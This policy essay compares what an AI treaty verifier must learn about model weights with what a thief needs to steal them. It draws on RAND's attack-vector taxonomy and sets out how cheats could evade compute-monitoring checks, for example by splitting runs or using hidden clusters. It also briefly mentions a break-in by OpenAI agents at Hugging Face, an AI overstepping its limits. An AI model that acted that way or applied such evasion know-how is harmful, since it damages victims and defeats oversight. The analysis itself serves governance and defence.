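# What AI treaty verifiers need to know about model weights, and what thieves need to know

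## Model weights, treaty verification and the question of overlap

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model learns in training. Anyone with a copy of the file containing them can run the model, so governments and companies have strong reasons to guard the weights of their most capable models. But a treaty limiting advanced AI would require each member state to disclose a good deal about those models to the other members, or to an international body, so that they could check its compliance. Some of this information might help a spy or a criminal steal the weights.

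The think tank IFP recommends both that US agencies agree on security guidelines for protecting model weights from theft and that the US government use its talks with China to prepare verification measures. Whether one state can do both depends on how much of the information that reassures a treaty partner would also help a thief.

### What a stolen copy is worth

A modern AI model has two parts, an architecture and a set of weights. The architecture is the arrangement of calculations that turns an input into an output, and engineers fix it before training begins. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations, mostly as multipliers, and they start out close to random. Training runs the model on enormous amounts of data, measures how far each output is from the right one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. When training stops, the weights hold what the model has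 learnt. Running the finished model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights and doing the calculations. It requires neither the training data nor the people who built the model.

A thief would rather have the weights than anything else in the building. RAND, an American research organisation, points out in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) that they are the end product of everything costly in AI development: computing power ("compute"), data and improvements in training method. A rival who wants the same model without stealing it has to assemble all of these. A rival with the weights needs only the architecture and enough compute to run the model (inference). The architecture is simple enough for an engineer to memorise, and the thief might be able to work it out from the structure of the weights anyway. RAND's cost figures are now out of date, but they show how much more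 it costs to train a model than to run it. RAND put the training of GPT-4 at a reported $78 million and inference at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments), so the training budget would have paid for more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The thief also escapes the restrictions and monitoring that a developer imposes on its customers.

A stolen copy of a model's weights gives a thief nearly all of the model's value. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) treats the know-how behind a model as a separate asset, spread across code, documents, conversations and memories. Careful study of the weights can reveal some of this know-how, but a thief who has only the weights can run the current model and may still be unable to build the next one. Advances in know-how also make models outdated quickly. The same researchers report that the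 compute a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

How much a thief would gain from stealing model weights depends on the thief's own capabilities. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind American ones, and lists weight theft as one way a follower can keep up. On that estimate, a Chinese laboratory that stole the best American model could run a model roughly half a year ahead of its own, though the advantage would fade as newer models appeared. A criminal group with no research programme would gain far more, relative to what it could otherwise do.

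The owner of stolen weights cannot get them back. Stealing a file leaves the original in place, so the owner may not notice. The thief can easily make more copies, and no search could establish that every copy had been deleted. Fixing the security flaw afterwards prevents only future thefts. By 2024, RAND had counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. It cites press reports on a Meta language model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Developers have since tightened their defences. Anthropic now trains its sensitive models on isolated computing clusters to make the weights harder to steal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

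### Who verifies whom, and with what

Verification means finding out whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) calls an agreement verifiable to the extent that the states in it can determine whether the others comply, and judges that many possible AI agreements would be verifiable, some with existing hardware. The verifier is the state or international body that does the checking. The inspected party is the state being checked, together with the companies under its jurisdiction. In a treaty between rivals, each side is both verifier and inspected party.

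Nuclear practice offers two models of verification. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, a newsletter essay written with James McKeon, Panda (2026) complains that AI writers fail to distinguish between them. In the first, the International Atomic Energy Agency checks within states that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian. In the second, arms control verification, states check whether each other is observing the limits they agreed. Arms control verification can be very intrusive, as under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, or entirely remote, as with the monitoring network of the nuclear test ban treaty.

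A treaty on weights would need to draw on both models, because states would sign it but companies hold most of the files. Mark Daley, writing in War on the Rocks in August 2026, sketches how the two might be combined in a US–China agreement to declare large training runs in advance. National law would require laboratories, cloud providers and the operators of big computing clusters to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly governed secretariat would receive narrowly specified reports, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach.

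Arrangements of this kind often use three instruments. A declaration is a statement of facts that the treaty requires from a party, such as how many models it has above a certain size. National technical means (NTM) are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites, for checking compliance from outside. A concealment ban forbids deliberate hiding that impedes verification, such as roofing over missile silos to block the view of the other side's satellites. The instruments depend on one another, because declarations need to be checked and satellites are a poor way to check them if the other side is allowed to hide whatever it likes.

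Weights fit this scheme badly. Satellites can photograph a data centre and its power supply but not the files inside, so a weights treaty would have to rely more on declarations and access than missile treaties did. And much of what developers do to protect weights, from isolating networks to limiting who knows where the copies are, is deliberate hiding.

No treaty limiting advanced AI is in force. On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists checks by independent experts among the four guardrails that Britain hopes to put into a "Manchester Compact" during its G20 presidency in 2027. President Trump has dismissed international guardrails, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). The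 United States and China agreed in September to set up a channel for AI incidents, but it was not yet operating by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Later in November the two presidents agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions that use AI, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trager (2026), in *Πώς να επιβραδύνετε τον αγώνα της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, the Greek translation of a *Foreign Affairs* essay, sees little hope for now of a binding treaty between the United States and China on the pace of AI.

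### Why arms control is rare

The difficulty is much older than AI. Arms races are expensive, and two rivals who both stopped would usually end up in the same relative position with more money, yet they seldom agree to stop. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this is because inspections can reveal too much. They find the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, incomplete because a state that wants to prove its good faith can let the other side inspect. A deal has to make the inspected state's behaviour transparent enough to show compliance. It also has to leave that state secure, which means that monitoring must not give the other side too large a military advantage. No deal is possible when the transparency needed to show compliance would make the inspected state insecure.

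They make the point with a bargaining model. One state could secretly invest in arms, at a cost *k* in each period, with a probability λ that the investment succeeds. The other state detects an unsuccessful investment with probability τ; a successful one becomes known at once. Let *S* be the total value that the deal saves the two sides compared with its collapse, *G* the amount by which the cheat would be better off newly armed than under punishment, and δ the weight that the states give to the next period relative to the present one. The would-be cheat keeps the deal if

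δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]*S* ≥ δλ*G* − *k*.

The left side is the cheat's expected loss, which is the largest reward the other state could offer for compliance multiplied by the chance that the cheating is detected. The right side is the expected net gain from cheating. The larger that gain, the better the monitoring has to be, so the inequality sets a minimum for τ. If satellites and spies can meet that minimum on their own, the states can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed deal, with no inspectors. If not, the inspected party has to open up. That raises τ, but it may also raise what the verifier could gain by attacking or arming using what it has learnt. Beyond a certain level of openness, the verifier would rather exploit the information than keep the agreement, which sets a maximum for τ. An open deal is possible only if the minimum is no higher than the maximum.

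In the model, secret cheating prevents an arms control deal only when inspection also reveals something of military use. If inspection revealed nothing of military use, there would be no ceiling, and the two states would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat and even with imperfect monitoring.

The historical cases fit reasonably well. Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections, because Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use what the inspectors learnt to overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers limited the building of large warships, which spies could count, but Britain resisted the inspections that a broader agreement would have required because it feared exposing its weaknesses. Most Cold War agreements covered only arms that each side could monitor by its own means. Coe and Vaynman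 calculate that the arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of all global arming in the past two centuries, though they involved only a small number of negotiations.

Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* objects that the espionage problem becomes relevant only once both sides are open to an agreement in principle, and Panda similarly regards politics as the main obstacle to robust nuclear verification. The objection seems right, since solving the information problem would not produce a treaty between governments that did not want one. But if the problem is left unsolved, it could still prevent a treaty that both governments want.

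### The same trade-off for weights

Coe and Vaynman argue that the severity of the trade-off depends on what is being limited and what other secrets lie near it. Things that are small, quick to produce and hard to tell from civilian goods require closer inspection. Warships, for example, should be easier to limit without inspectors than cyber weapons of similar impact. By this standard, weights are extremely difficult to limit, while the machines that train them are much less so. War on the Rocks places large computing clusters between missile silos, which are easy to see and recognise, and biotechnology, where the same vessel may brew beer or produce a biological agent. A cluster is a large industrial installation, but it may serve commercial products, permitted research and intelligence analysis at the same time, so a monitor checking one training run could learn a good deal about the other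 work. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* finds the trade-off sharpest where basic information, such as location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic secrets.

Weights also change the trade-off. An inspector at a missile base may learn how to destroy the missiles but does not acquire one, whereas an inspector who learns enough about how a laboratory stores its weights may help their government acquire the capability that the treaty was meant to limit. Anything a verifier holds may also leak to a third state or a criminal group. In Coe and Vaynman's model, an inspected party that grows nervous can end access, but doing so does not recover a copy of the weights that has already been taken.

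For weights, then, the trade-off becomes a comparison between two sets of information: what a verifier needs for assurance, and what a thief could use. If the sets were identical, every gain in transparency would be a gain for the thief. If they had nothing in common, the ceiling on openness would disappear, at least so far as theft is concerned, and a treaty could ask for everything the verifier needed. The hopeful view is that the truth lies near the second case. Set out in full, it is an argument with five premises:

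1. It is possible to list what a verifier must know about weights to judge compliance.
2. It is possible to list what a thief must know to copy them.
3. The two lists overlap little.
4. Drafters can write a rule along the gap, one that requires the facts on the verifier's list and protects those on the thief's.
5. The rule still works when some of the parties cheat or spy.

Therefore a treaty can require enough disclosure for assurance without giving away the weights.

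The facts a verifier needs depend on what the treaty forbids. Verifying a cap on training, like the one in the draft *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), requires different facts from verifying a ban on possessing certain models. More than one set of facts may also be sufficient. The verifier needs a high enough chance of catching a violation, and if two sets of facts provide it, the treaty can require the one that helps thieves less.

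Different thieves need to know different things. An amateur may be stuck without a fact that an intelligence service could find out in an afternoon, so it makes little sense to call a fact dangerous without saying who doesn't already know it. RAND accordingly rates each of its attack vectors, the types of method a thief could use to get closer to the weights, against five classes of attacker.

Counting shared items will not show how large the overlap is, because one shared fact could matter more than twenty others, and facts that are harmless alone may be revealing together. Collateral inference means learning something secret by combining facts that a party disclosed for another purpose. In War on the Rocks, Daley gives the example of a series of summary reports on chip use. An analyst might use them to reconstruct the rhythm of a laboratory's experiments, and might learn more by adding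 data on power consumption, satellite images and hiring. A state also has to consider what better systems will one day extract from the data it hands over now.

Even if verifiers and thieves needed to know very different things, that would not guarantee a usable rule. A treaty has to specify which facts an official must hand over and how precisely, such as whether to name the country, city or room where a copy is kept. Daley would also require what he calls filterability, meaning that the inspected party can check what the monitors collected and kept.

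The last premise most resembles the older history of arms control. A state with an undeclared copy of a model could cite the security of its weights as a reason to keep inspectors out of the building where the copy runs. A state that wanted to steal weights could present its questions about another state's defences as questions about compliance. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors shows how hard it can be for outsiders to tell such motives apart. Its refusals looked to the rest of the world like an attempt to hide prohibited weapons, even though it had none left.

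## What a verifier needs to know

The facts a verifier needs depend on what the treaty forbids, so drafters should start with the inspected party's promise and work back to what would verify it. If they start by listing everything worth knowing about a model, they will ask for more than any single promise requires.

A declaration could cover five facts about a model: that it exists, how many copies there are, how much compute was used to train it, who has custody of it (which organisation and which people hold the weights and are responsible for them), and where each copy is stored. A party can state any of these in more or less detail.

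| Fact | Coarse | Finer | Finest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence | The party has at least one model above a threshold | How many, each with an identifying code | The size, architecture and abilities of each |
| Number of copies | Few or many | An exact count | A list, with the purpose of each copy |
| Training compute | Above or below a threshold | A total, to within a factor of two | A log of every training run |
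| Custody | The country | The company that answers for the weights | The teams and named staff with access |
| Storage site | The country | The facility | The room, machine and network address |

The identifying code could be a commitment, a short code computed from the file that fixes its contents without revealing them.

### A worked example

Suppose a company trains a model on 17 trillion tokens. The model has 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, but each token passes through only part of the network and uses 500 billion of them.

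Engineers estimate training compute with the rule of thumb *C* ≈ 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of active parameters and *D* the number of tokens. The answer comes out in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication. To produce an output, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per active parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much arithmetic, which makes six operations in all. For this model,

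*C* ≈ 6 × (5 × 10¹¹) × (1.7 × 10¹³) ≈ 5.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

If the company has 20,000 chips that can each do 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and they average 40 per cent of that speed, the cluster does 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second and finishes training in about 74 days. The weights file holds all 2 trillion parameters, active or not. At one byte each, they take up 2 terabytes (TB), which fits on a portable drive.

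The company can calculate the compute figure from *N* and *D*, which developers usually keep secret. An outsider can estimate it from the hardware by multiplying chips by days, but has to guess what fraction of full speed the chips ran at. A verifier who knows only that 20,000 chips ran for 74 days at somewhere between 30 and 50 per cent of full speed can place the total between 3.8 × 10²⁵ and 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is enough to show that the company stayed under a cap of 10²⁶, but not whether it stayed under a cap of 5 × 10²⁵. The precision a verifier needs therefore depends on how close the model's compute is to the cap, and a treaty could require a rough figure from most developers and a more precise one only from those near the limit.

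### What each obligation requires

If a treaty requires a party to declare every model above a certain size, the party has to identify each model separately. If it declared only a total of seven and was caught with an eighth, it could claim the eighth was one of the seven. The verifier needs to know whether each model's training compute is above the threshold, but not the exact amount, and the name of a company that is responsible for the model. It doesn't need to know how many copies exist or where they are, because the duty to declare a model is the same whether there is one copy or a thousand.

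A cap on training compute concerns the training run more than the weights it produces. A company has complied with the cap or broken it before anyone copies the weights. The verifier needs to know how much compute each large run used. It also needs to know which earlier model, if any, the run started from, because a company could otherwise split one forbidden run into several permitted ones. It needs to know where the chips are, rather than where the weights are stored.

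If the treaty requires testing before deployment, the verifier has to confirm that every copy in use matches the file the testers examined, because a company might submit a tame version and deploy another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, that trying out the public product would miss non-public uses such as cyber attacks and risky in-house research. A dishonest company might also recognise the test questions and rig the answers, and a model's behaviour may not show how it was trained.

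A ban on transferring weights is much more demanding to verify. It forbids sending a copy to someone else, so the verifier would want to know how many copies exist, which organisation holds each one, and in which country. Training compute matters only for defining which models the ban covers.

| | Duty to declare | Cap on training compute | Duty to test before deployment | Ban on transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
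| Existence | Each model, identified | Each large run and its starting model | Each deployed model, matched to the tested file | Each covered model, identified |
| Number of copies | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed if all copies in service match | Exact count |
| Training compute | Above or below the line | A figure, finer near the cap | Above or below the line | Above or below the line |
| Custody | Company | Company that ran the training | Company that deploys | Every organisation with a copy |
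| Storage site | Not needed | Not needed, but chip sites are | At most, the data centres where it runs | Country of every copy |

A verifier can check most of these obligations without knowing how many copies of the weights exist, and all of them without knowing which room or machine holds a copy. The verifier needs to know more only when a rule covers moving the weights file itself, rather than making or using models.

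### Checking that a declaration is true and complete

A party can lie in a declaration or leave things out of it. Baker and colleagues divide the verifier's task into four subgoals:

1. Declared work is accurate: the party really did the training or other computing that it reports.
2. Declared models have the required properties.
3. Known data centres are fully accounted for, with no large undeclared use of their chips.
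4. No hidden data centres or clusters exist that the party could use for violations.

If all four hold, the party cannot have used AI chips on a large scale in breach of the rules.

For the worked model, the first subgoal means checking that the company did not understate the run. A verifier could repeat a sample of the declared work on trusted machines (recomputation) and see whether the results match. It could also check whether the declared *N* and *D* imply about as much arithmetic as 20,000 chips could do in 74 days. The second subgoal covers honest declarations that still describe a violation. The company might report the model openly and hope nobody notices a missing approval, or prohibited biological sequences in the training data.

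The third requires careful bookkeeping, because small errors matter. If the inspected party has 200,000 chips of this kind in declared data centres, those chips can do about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in a year at 40 per cent utilisation. A secret run the size of the worked model would use 2 per cent of that, so a verifier who can explain 95 per cent of the chips' time has not ruled it out.

To pass the fourth check, a cheat would have to acquire 20,000 chips unnoticed and supply them with perhaps 20 to 30 megawatts of power. The chips could be hidden in a secret building or, as Baker and colleagues point out, in an undeclared cluster inside a data centre that the verifier already knows about.

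A well-informed cheat will choose the route where detection is least likely, so the four checks are only as good as the weakest one. If three checks each catch 90 per cent of violations and the fourth catches 30 per cent, the chance of detection is about 30 per cent. A cheat could also split a violation, doing half of a forbidden run in the unexplained hours of a declared data centre and half in a hidden one. To counter this, the paper suggests setting the threshold for each check at half the treaty's limit.

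Baker and colleagues find six largely independent ways to carry out all four checks. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. In 2025 the researchers expected that the technical methods could be circumvented until engineers substantially improved them. The methods that rely on people could provide some assurance with little preparation, but how much depends on how many people a cheat has to involve and how loyal those people are.

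In this scheme, companies would declare a great deal, including the weights themselves, the training code and the data. They would submit it to technology designed to release little more than a verdict, so the verifier would learn much less than the companies submit. Whether such technology can be trusted is a separate question. The five facts above are the ones a human official would need to know.

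### Counting chips and counting copies

All of this accounting is about chips. Baker and colleagues found other resources less suitable to track, because electricity has too many other uses and stored data takes up too little space. AI chips are specialised and expensive, and a developer needs thousands of them for a leading model. Few companies make them, so a verifier can track new ones from the factory.

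Copying the worked model's 2 TB file, by contrast, leaves no physical trace. A computer may log the copying, but the inspected party controls the log and can use a machine that keeps none. If the party declares twelve copies, a verifier can confirm that those twelve exist and can disprove the declaration by finding another, but no search can confirm that there are no others.

Even an honest company might struggle to say how many copies of a model's weights it has at a given time, partly because it is unclear what to count as a copy. A company that serves customers loads the weights into many groups of chips at once, with the number rising and falling with demand, and there are also backups. A version compressed to half a byte per parameter may behave much like the original, and a version with a little extra training may differ slightly in every parameter.

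A treaty could instead count the machines able to run a copy. Chips can run a model at normal speed only if its weights fit in their own memory. An H100, the Nvidia chip that many proposals use as a yardstick, has 80 gigabytes, so the worked model needs at least 25 of them at one byte per parameter. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would require monitoring of any linked group of chips with more computing power or memory than 16 H100s. The memory limit is meant to stop developers from spreading a training run over many small clusters, but it would also cover anyone running the worked model at that size. It would not cover the compressed version, which at 1 TB fits on 13 chips. Nor would it cover a copy stored unused on a drive, although sending that drive abroad would already break a transfer ban.

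Another approach would make the number of copies matter less. Baker and colleagues mention the possibility of verifying that a model stays contained. Copies of the weights would be encrypted, and only chips with the right built-in controls could decrypt them, so an extra copy would be useless without a monitored chip. They think chip features or network taps might support this kind of verification. Sensors and whistleblowers probably could not, because running a few copies takes few people and little power. The method also cannot help if an unencrypted copy got out before the model entered the scheme.

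A transfer ban thus depends on a fact that the verifier cannot establish directly. States could still agree to a ban and rely on intelligence or defectors to expose violations. But requiring each party to declare how many copies it has would add little assurance, since the figure would be reliable only if the party were honest.

### What the MIRI draft requires

The most detailed treaty text so far comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The draft, dated November 2025 and since revised, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of an existing model above 10²³ FLOP. A party would have to report any run above 10²² FLOP before it began, and on-site inspectors from both the United States and China would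 have to approve the run in writing.

The model in the worked example is 51 times over the main limit. Its 20,000 chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 35 hours, 10²³ in three and a half hours and 10²² in 21 minutes. The methods of Baker and colleagues are meant for activity that occupies thousands of chips for several months. In three months, 3,000 of the example's chips would do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nine times the level at which the MIRI ban begins. With limits this low, rough accounting could miss many violations, which helps to explain why the draft relies on on-site inspectors and requires parties to gather nearly all their AI chips into monitored facilities.

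To check a cap on training, a verifier needs a compute total for each large run and enough information about the chips to show that there were no other large runs. Two of the draft's demands match these needs. Parties must estimate each run's FLOP in advance. Within 120 days they must also submit a register of their chip clusters, and then update it at least every 90 days. The register gives the location, type and quantity of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and their interconnects, the links that allow chips to work together. It is detailed, but it describes machines and contains no direct information about weights. Serial numbers help an inspector notice that someone has moved or swapped a chip, and interconnect details help the inspector decide whether a group of chips counts as one cluster.

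Other demands go well beyond the short list. The report on a run must include all the training code and all the training data, which officials may examine under supervision. On request, a party must also provide checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training) and the finished model. Checkpoints contain the weights themselves, so the draft has to add security rules that would be unnecessary if the verifier received only a number. The draft also envisages interviews with researchers.

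MIRI wants this information because its draft treaty does more than cap training compute. The draft also prohibits certain AI research and allows runs above 10²² FLOP to use only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors can tell which techniques a company used from its code, but not from a compute total. Interviews help inspectors check compliance with the research ban, which MIRI considers practical to verify partly because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills. The international body may also pause a run if the model shows worrying abilities, so someone has to test its checkpoints. States that wanted only the cap could leave out the interviews and the checkpoints, and could replace full access to code and data with a narrower check on the compute total.

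Neither the article on training nor the one on chips covers how many copies of a model exist or where they are stored. Tracking copies of older models would be hopeless anyway. MIRI estimates that by mid-2025 there were between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP, and the developers of many had released the weights openly. The draft allows for continued use of these models and is meant only to prevent large modifications to them.

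### Whether training compute is still the right fact

MIRI would have preferred to limit what models can do. Nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so the draft limits compute instead, as "an available proxy". Compute has become a less accurate proxy, and some of the best evidence of this comes from a developer.

OpenAI's chief scientist suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, objects in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Figures in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report on the article by IT之家, show how much that stage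 can change. Three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than its o3 model (0.876 against 0.902) but also a lower capability score (137 against 149), so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. The index scores come from tests with varying set-ups, so small differences mean little, but the 12-point gap between GPT-4.5 and o3 is hard to dismiss.

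A rule based on compute rather than loss could count the compute used in both stages, as the MIRI definition of a training run does, and so avoid this gap. But total compute has its own problems. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan also disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan credits rapid progress in algorithms.

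This matters because 10²⁶ has served as a legal threshold. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, blames that omission on reliance on the 10²⁶ threshold, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs，近期 AI 能力提升相比算力更依赖于算法改进*. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵. The worked model, at 5.1 × 10²⁵, is below the old threshold but above the recommended one.

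On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called the disclosure bad news for most proposed agreements that rely on verifying compute, because unmonitored clusters might soon be large enough to be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that it depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. Anthropic's statement covers most of its models, and the strongest may well have used more. If a model needed 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and methods then became three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ FLOP to match it. Nesov's reading seems better for now, because the amount of compute to watch for has shrunk but is still far beyond what a small group of chips can do. At full speed, 16 H100s would need about a century to train the worked model.

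A harder problem is that the compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling, by two-thirds a year according to an estimate cited in the MIRI draft. At that rate, in a little over three and a half years a developer could match the worked model with less than 10²⁴ FLOP, which is within MIRI's limit. A treaty would have to either keep lowering its thresholds and inspect ever smaller clusters, or slow the research that makes training more efficient. MIRI chose to restrict research, and much of its demand for code and interviews comes from that choice. The case for asking about methods too gets stronger the longer a treaty relies on compute alone.

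Several recent proposals would have developers report other things. Kaplan favours a combination that includes tests of finished models and auditors inside the laboratories. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes reporting how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the AI's actions, and how the company divides its compute. A panel advising California's governor would have developers disclose the compute they use to automate AI development, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026).

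Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, work out the accounting in more detail. Companies would log every job on their chips, recording the chip-hours, the type of work and, depending on the job, the model and data involved. They would then publish the share of computing used to make models more capable, and an independent auditor would check it. Dean and Larsen consider their basic version too weak to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to misclassify work. They think further measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent. For the fleet of 200,000 chips described earlier, 6 per cent of a year's computing is enough to train the model in the worked example about three times. Such a log could show that a country had shifted most of its effort away from building stronger models, but it could not by itself rule out the training of one forbidden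 model.

These measures come closer to what governments worry about, but they also expose more. In November 2026 the independent evaluator METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, based on unusually deep access to the company. METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers catch up. A state is unlikely to give a rival the kind of evidence that a company withheld from the public even after inviting an evaluator in.

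Training compute is still worth requesting because a verifier can check it roughly from the chips, without seeing the model. It works better as a trigger for testing than as a measure of danger. If the threshold were 10²⁵ FLOP, the company in the example would declare that its model exceeds it. The uncertainty about how heavily its chips were used would not matter, since even the lowest estimate is almost four times the threshold. After declaring this, the company would have to get the model tested, and the results would determine what the company may do with the model.

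## What a thief needs to know

A thief needs three kinds of information to steal a model's weights. Target information covers which model is worth stealing. Location information covers where copies of the weights are and who looks after them. Access information covers how to get past whatever protects the file and leave with a copy.

Suppose the thief is after the 2-terabyte file in the worked example. Target information would include a report that the company's model is well ahead of its rivals'. Location information would include the name of the data centre or of an engineer who manages the storage. Access information might be a working password, an unpatched flaw in the software that protects the file, or knowledge that a particular night guard takes bribes.

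### Why access matters most

Only access information comes close to being enough. Knowing a target's location can be of little use on its own, as the attack on Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz shows. The plant's location was public knowledge by the time the Stuxnet cyber attack sabotaged it, but the attackers still used at least four software flaws unknown to the manufacturers. According to press reports cited by RAND (2024), they also attacked five suppliers and set up several front companies to get one mechanic inside. A thief must also get in, and then get out with the file.

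In a hypothetical case, a thief has an 80 per cent chance of finding a copy and a 5 per cent chance of getting it out once it is found, so the theft succeeds 4 per cent of the time. Telling the thief exactly where the copy is would raise that to 5 per cent. Access information that improved the odds of getting the copy out from 5 to 50 per cent would raise the overall chance of success to 40 per cent.

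Knowing where the weights are can matter more than tools to a thief who already has a powerful tool but little idea where to use it. Such tools are for sale. In 2024, RAND put the market price of a software flaw unknown to its manufacturer at between $10,000 and $2.5 million. Knowing the location can also be nearly enough when nobody is guarding the copy. One of the attack vectors RAND lists is an extra copy that the security team has neglected or forgotten, such as a backup, a checkpoint left over from training, or a temporary copy that a researcher never deleted.

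### RAND's study of attackers

RAND's 2024 study is the basis for most later work on weight security. The researchers interviewed 32 people: six government security specialists, six from the security industry, fourteen senior staff at leading AI companies, four independent AI experts who had worked at such companies, and two specialists in insider threats. From the interviews and published sources, they compiled 38 attack vectors in nine categories. They included a vector if they found a real attack that used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used secretly.

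The study sorts attackers into five classes by operational capacity (OC). It also describes five security levels, each meant to stop the attackers in the matching class.

| Class | Typical operation | People | Time | Budget up to | Matching level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur attempts | 1 | Days | $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 | SL2 |
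| OC3 | Crime syndicates; insiders | 10 | Months | $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 | A year | $10 million | SL4 |
| OC5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion | SL5 |

RAND puts insiders in the same class as crime syndicates because stopping either takes about the same investment, even though insiders have far less money and start with far more access.

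The experts helped score how feasible each vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score estimates the chance that a single operation by the most capable attackers in the class could carry out that step against an ordinary technology company with basic protection. The step has to bring the attacker closer to the weights but need not reach them. A 5 for bribery would therefore mean that the attacker could probably bribe somebody useful, even if stealing the weights remained unlikely. The scores are also rough, because some experts gave ranges or comments and the researchers looked for the centre of opinion instead of calculating an average.

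Eight of the 38 vectors scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for at least one of the two strongest. A company worried about criminals and insiders, but not states, could ignore those eight. That leaves up to 30 vectors on which a weaker attacker has some chance.

The scores for OC4 and OC5 matter most for a treaty between states, and they are the least certain. The experts agreed much more about weaker attackers than about stronger ones. Their views on defence ranged from thinking that SL3 measures would stop everybody to thinking that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. RAND thinks its estimates may be too low, partly because many of its national security interviewees said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

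The budgets in the table also help show what target and location information are worth. Suppose a copy could be at any of five sites, and checking a site costs $1 million and carries a 10 per cent risk of being noticed. A thief without the address checks three sites on average, at a cost of $3 million, and has about a 26 per cent chance of being noticed before the theft begins. A thief with the address spends $1 million and runs a 10 per cent risk. The $2 million saved is a fifth of an OC4 budget and almost nothing in an OC5 budget, although the lower risk would help both kinds of operation. Target information can save more, because an operation against the wrong company wastes the entire budget.

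The most capable states can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A fact that lets a state steal the weights with an OC4 operation instead of an OC5 one could therefore make them a routine target, when otherwise the state would have attempted the theft only if it were a top priority.

### What each kind of attack requires

The nine categories below are RAND's. The other two columns follow from RAND's descriptions and divide what the attacker must know into location and access.

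| Category | Where, or with whom | How to get in or out |
|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Which machines can reach the weights | The software they run, and a flaw in it |
| Compromising existing credentials | Whose accounts have access | A working password or key, or a way to trick its owner |
| Undermining the access control system | Which system guards the weights | A weakness in that system, or a secret it relies on |
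| Bypassing the main defences | Where a neglected copy or login route exists | Often little more |
| AI-specific attacks | For some attacks, nothing beyond the public product | Flaws in the machine-learning software, or how to learn from the model's answers |
| Unexpected access to data or networks | The rooms, cables and devices that carry useful data | The network layout, and where an isolated network meets the outside |
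| Unauthorised physical access | The building and the room | Locks, guards and routines |
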